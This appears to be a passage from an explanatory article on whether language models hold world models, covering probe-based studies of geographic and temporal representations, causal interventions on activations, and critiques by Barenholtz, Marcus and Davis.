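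In the Manhattan study, Beckmann and colleagues chose test intersections at random instead of holding out whole neighbourhoods, so most test intersections had close neighbours in the training set. They also found that the network did not arrange its intersections mainly by geography. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, clusters of similar intersection vectors matched the sets of legal moves at 0.574 and geographical clusters at 0.192. An R² of 0.988 therefore shows that a linear probe can recover a street map from the activations, but not that the network arranges them mainly by location.

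Leaving whole regions out of training can also reverse a comparison between models. Chu and colleagues compared versions of gpt-oss-20b that received locations either as written coordinates or as a continuous encoding. At familiar locations in Los Angeles, the version with written coordinates produced descriptions slightly closer to the originals, with a similarity score of 0.558 against 0.556. In regions absent from training, it scored 0.533 and the other version scored 0.552. The models wrote text rather than predicting coordinates, but the reversal illustrates why scores on familiar regions don't reliably predict scores on unfamiliar ones.

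### Whether the model uses what a probe decodes

All these tests analyse saved activations, so neither scrambled targets nor a control representation can show whether the language model relies on the directions a probe finds. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model is running and observe its output.

Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7b whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model unfinished sentences saying that a work "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron at different values, which could change the decade the model predicted.

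In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) used a coordinate probe to steer GPT-Neo, an older model with 1.3 billion parameters, as it named the country of a city. Moving the activations to bring the probe's prediction closer to the true location raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while moving them the other way lowered it by 50 points, to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had little room to improve. But a large enough change in any direction might also lower accuracy, and they tested random changes only in a separate experiment, where a classifier named the country. Random changes had no effect there, which makes this explanation of the drop less likely.

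In the Manhattan network, Beckmann and colleagues replaced the vector for the taxi's current intersection with that of another intersection near the goal. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that led from the new position to the goal, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. They also found a pair of directions that encode the bearing of the destination. Removing these cut the success rate on the longest rides from 94% to 23%, while removing a random pair left it at 94%.

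These results show that the network uses the identity of the intersection and the bearing of its destination. Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that it uses the latitude and longitude directions, although a probe decodes both almost perfectly. A network could navigate from the identity of its current intersection and the moves that are legal there, without using the coordinates.

### What each side concludes

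Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that language models "possess basic ingredients of a world model", but they only conjecture that these ingredients belong to a larger causal model used for inference and prediction. They also expect the underlying structure to be a hierarchy of reference points at several scales, with each place represented as a combination of the nearest ones. This resembles the hierarchy of regional features that their holdouts could not rule out. Part of the dispute is therefore about how fine-grained and well connected such a hierarchy must be to count as a map.

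Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding and success on new entities do not distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. He recommends that every such study report a static baseline on the same items and describe the size and kind of the model's advantage. He does not claim that language models lack world models, and his own results allow for a real advantage, since Llama-2-7B orders places within countries better than any static vectors he tried.

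Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, responded soon after the original paper appeared, accepting its results but rejecting its interpretation. He argued that a correlation between where cities are and what people write about them is "no substitute for a map", and that earlier methods had already extracted such correlations from text. The abstract he quoted claimed "literal world models", a phrase the later version does not contain. He also doubted that language models did better than the earlier methods. Barenholtz's comparison contradicts him for places, where Llama-2-7B is clearly more accurate, but supports him for years of death, where entity vectors do about as well.

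Marcus pointed out that the probe had placed some North American cities in the Atlantic, and that its longitudes run from −180° to 180° without wrapping around. Both faults may come from the probe. When a linear regression can't separate American names from British ones, it tends to predict a point between the two countries, and the researchers chose the longitude scale when they set the targets.

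The computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed a sharper test, which Marcus quotes. A researcher would take a city that the probe puts in the ocean, ask the language model for its distance from a city that the probe places correctly, and check whether the answer matches the decoded position or the true one. Davis expected the model not to use the decoded position. If the answer matched the true position, either the probe would have decoded the model's representation incorrectly or the model would have found the distance in some other way.
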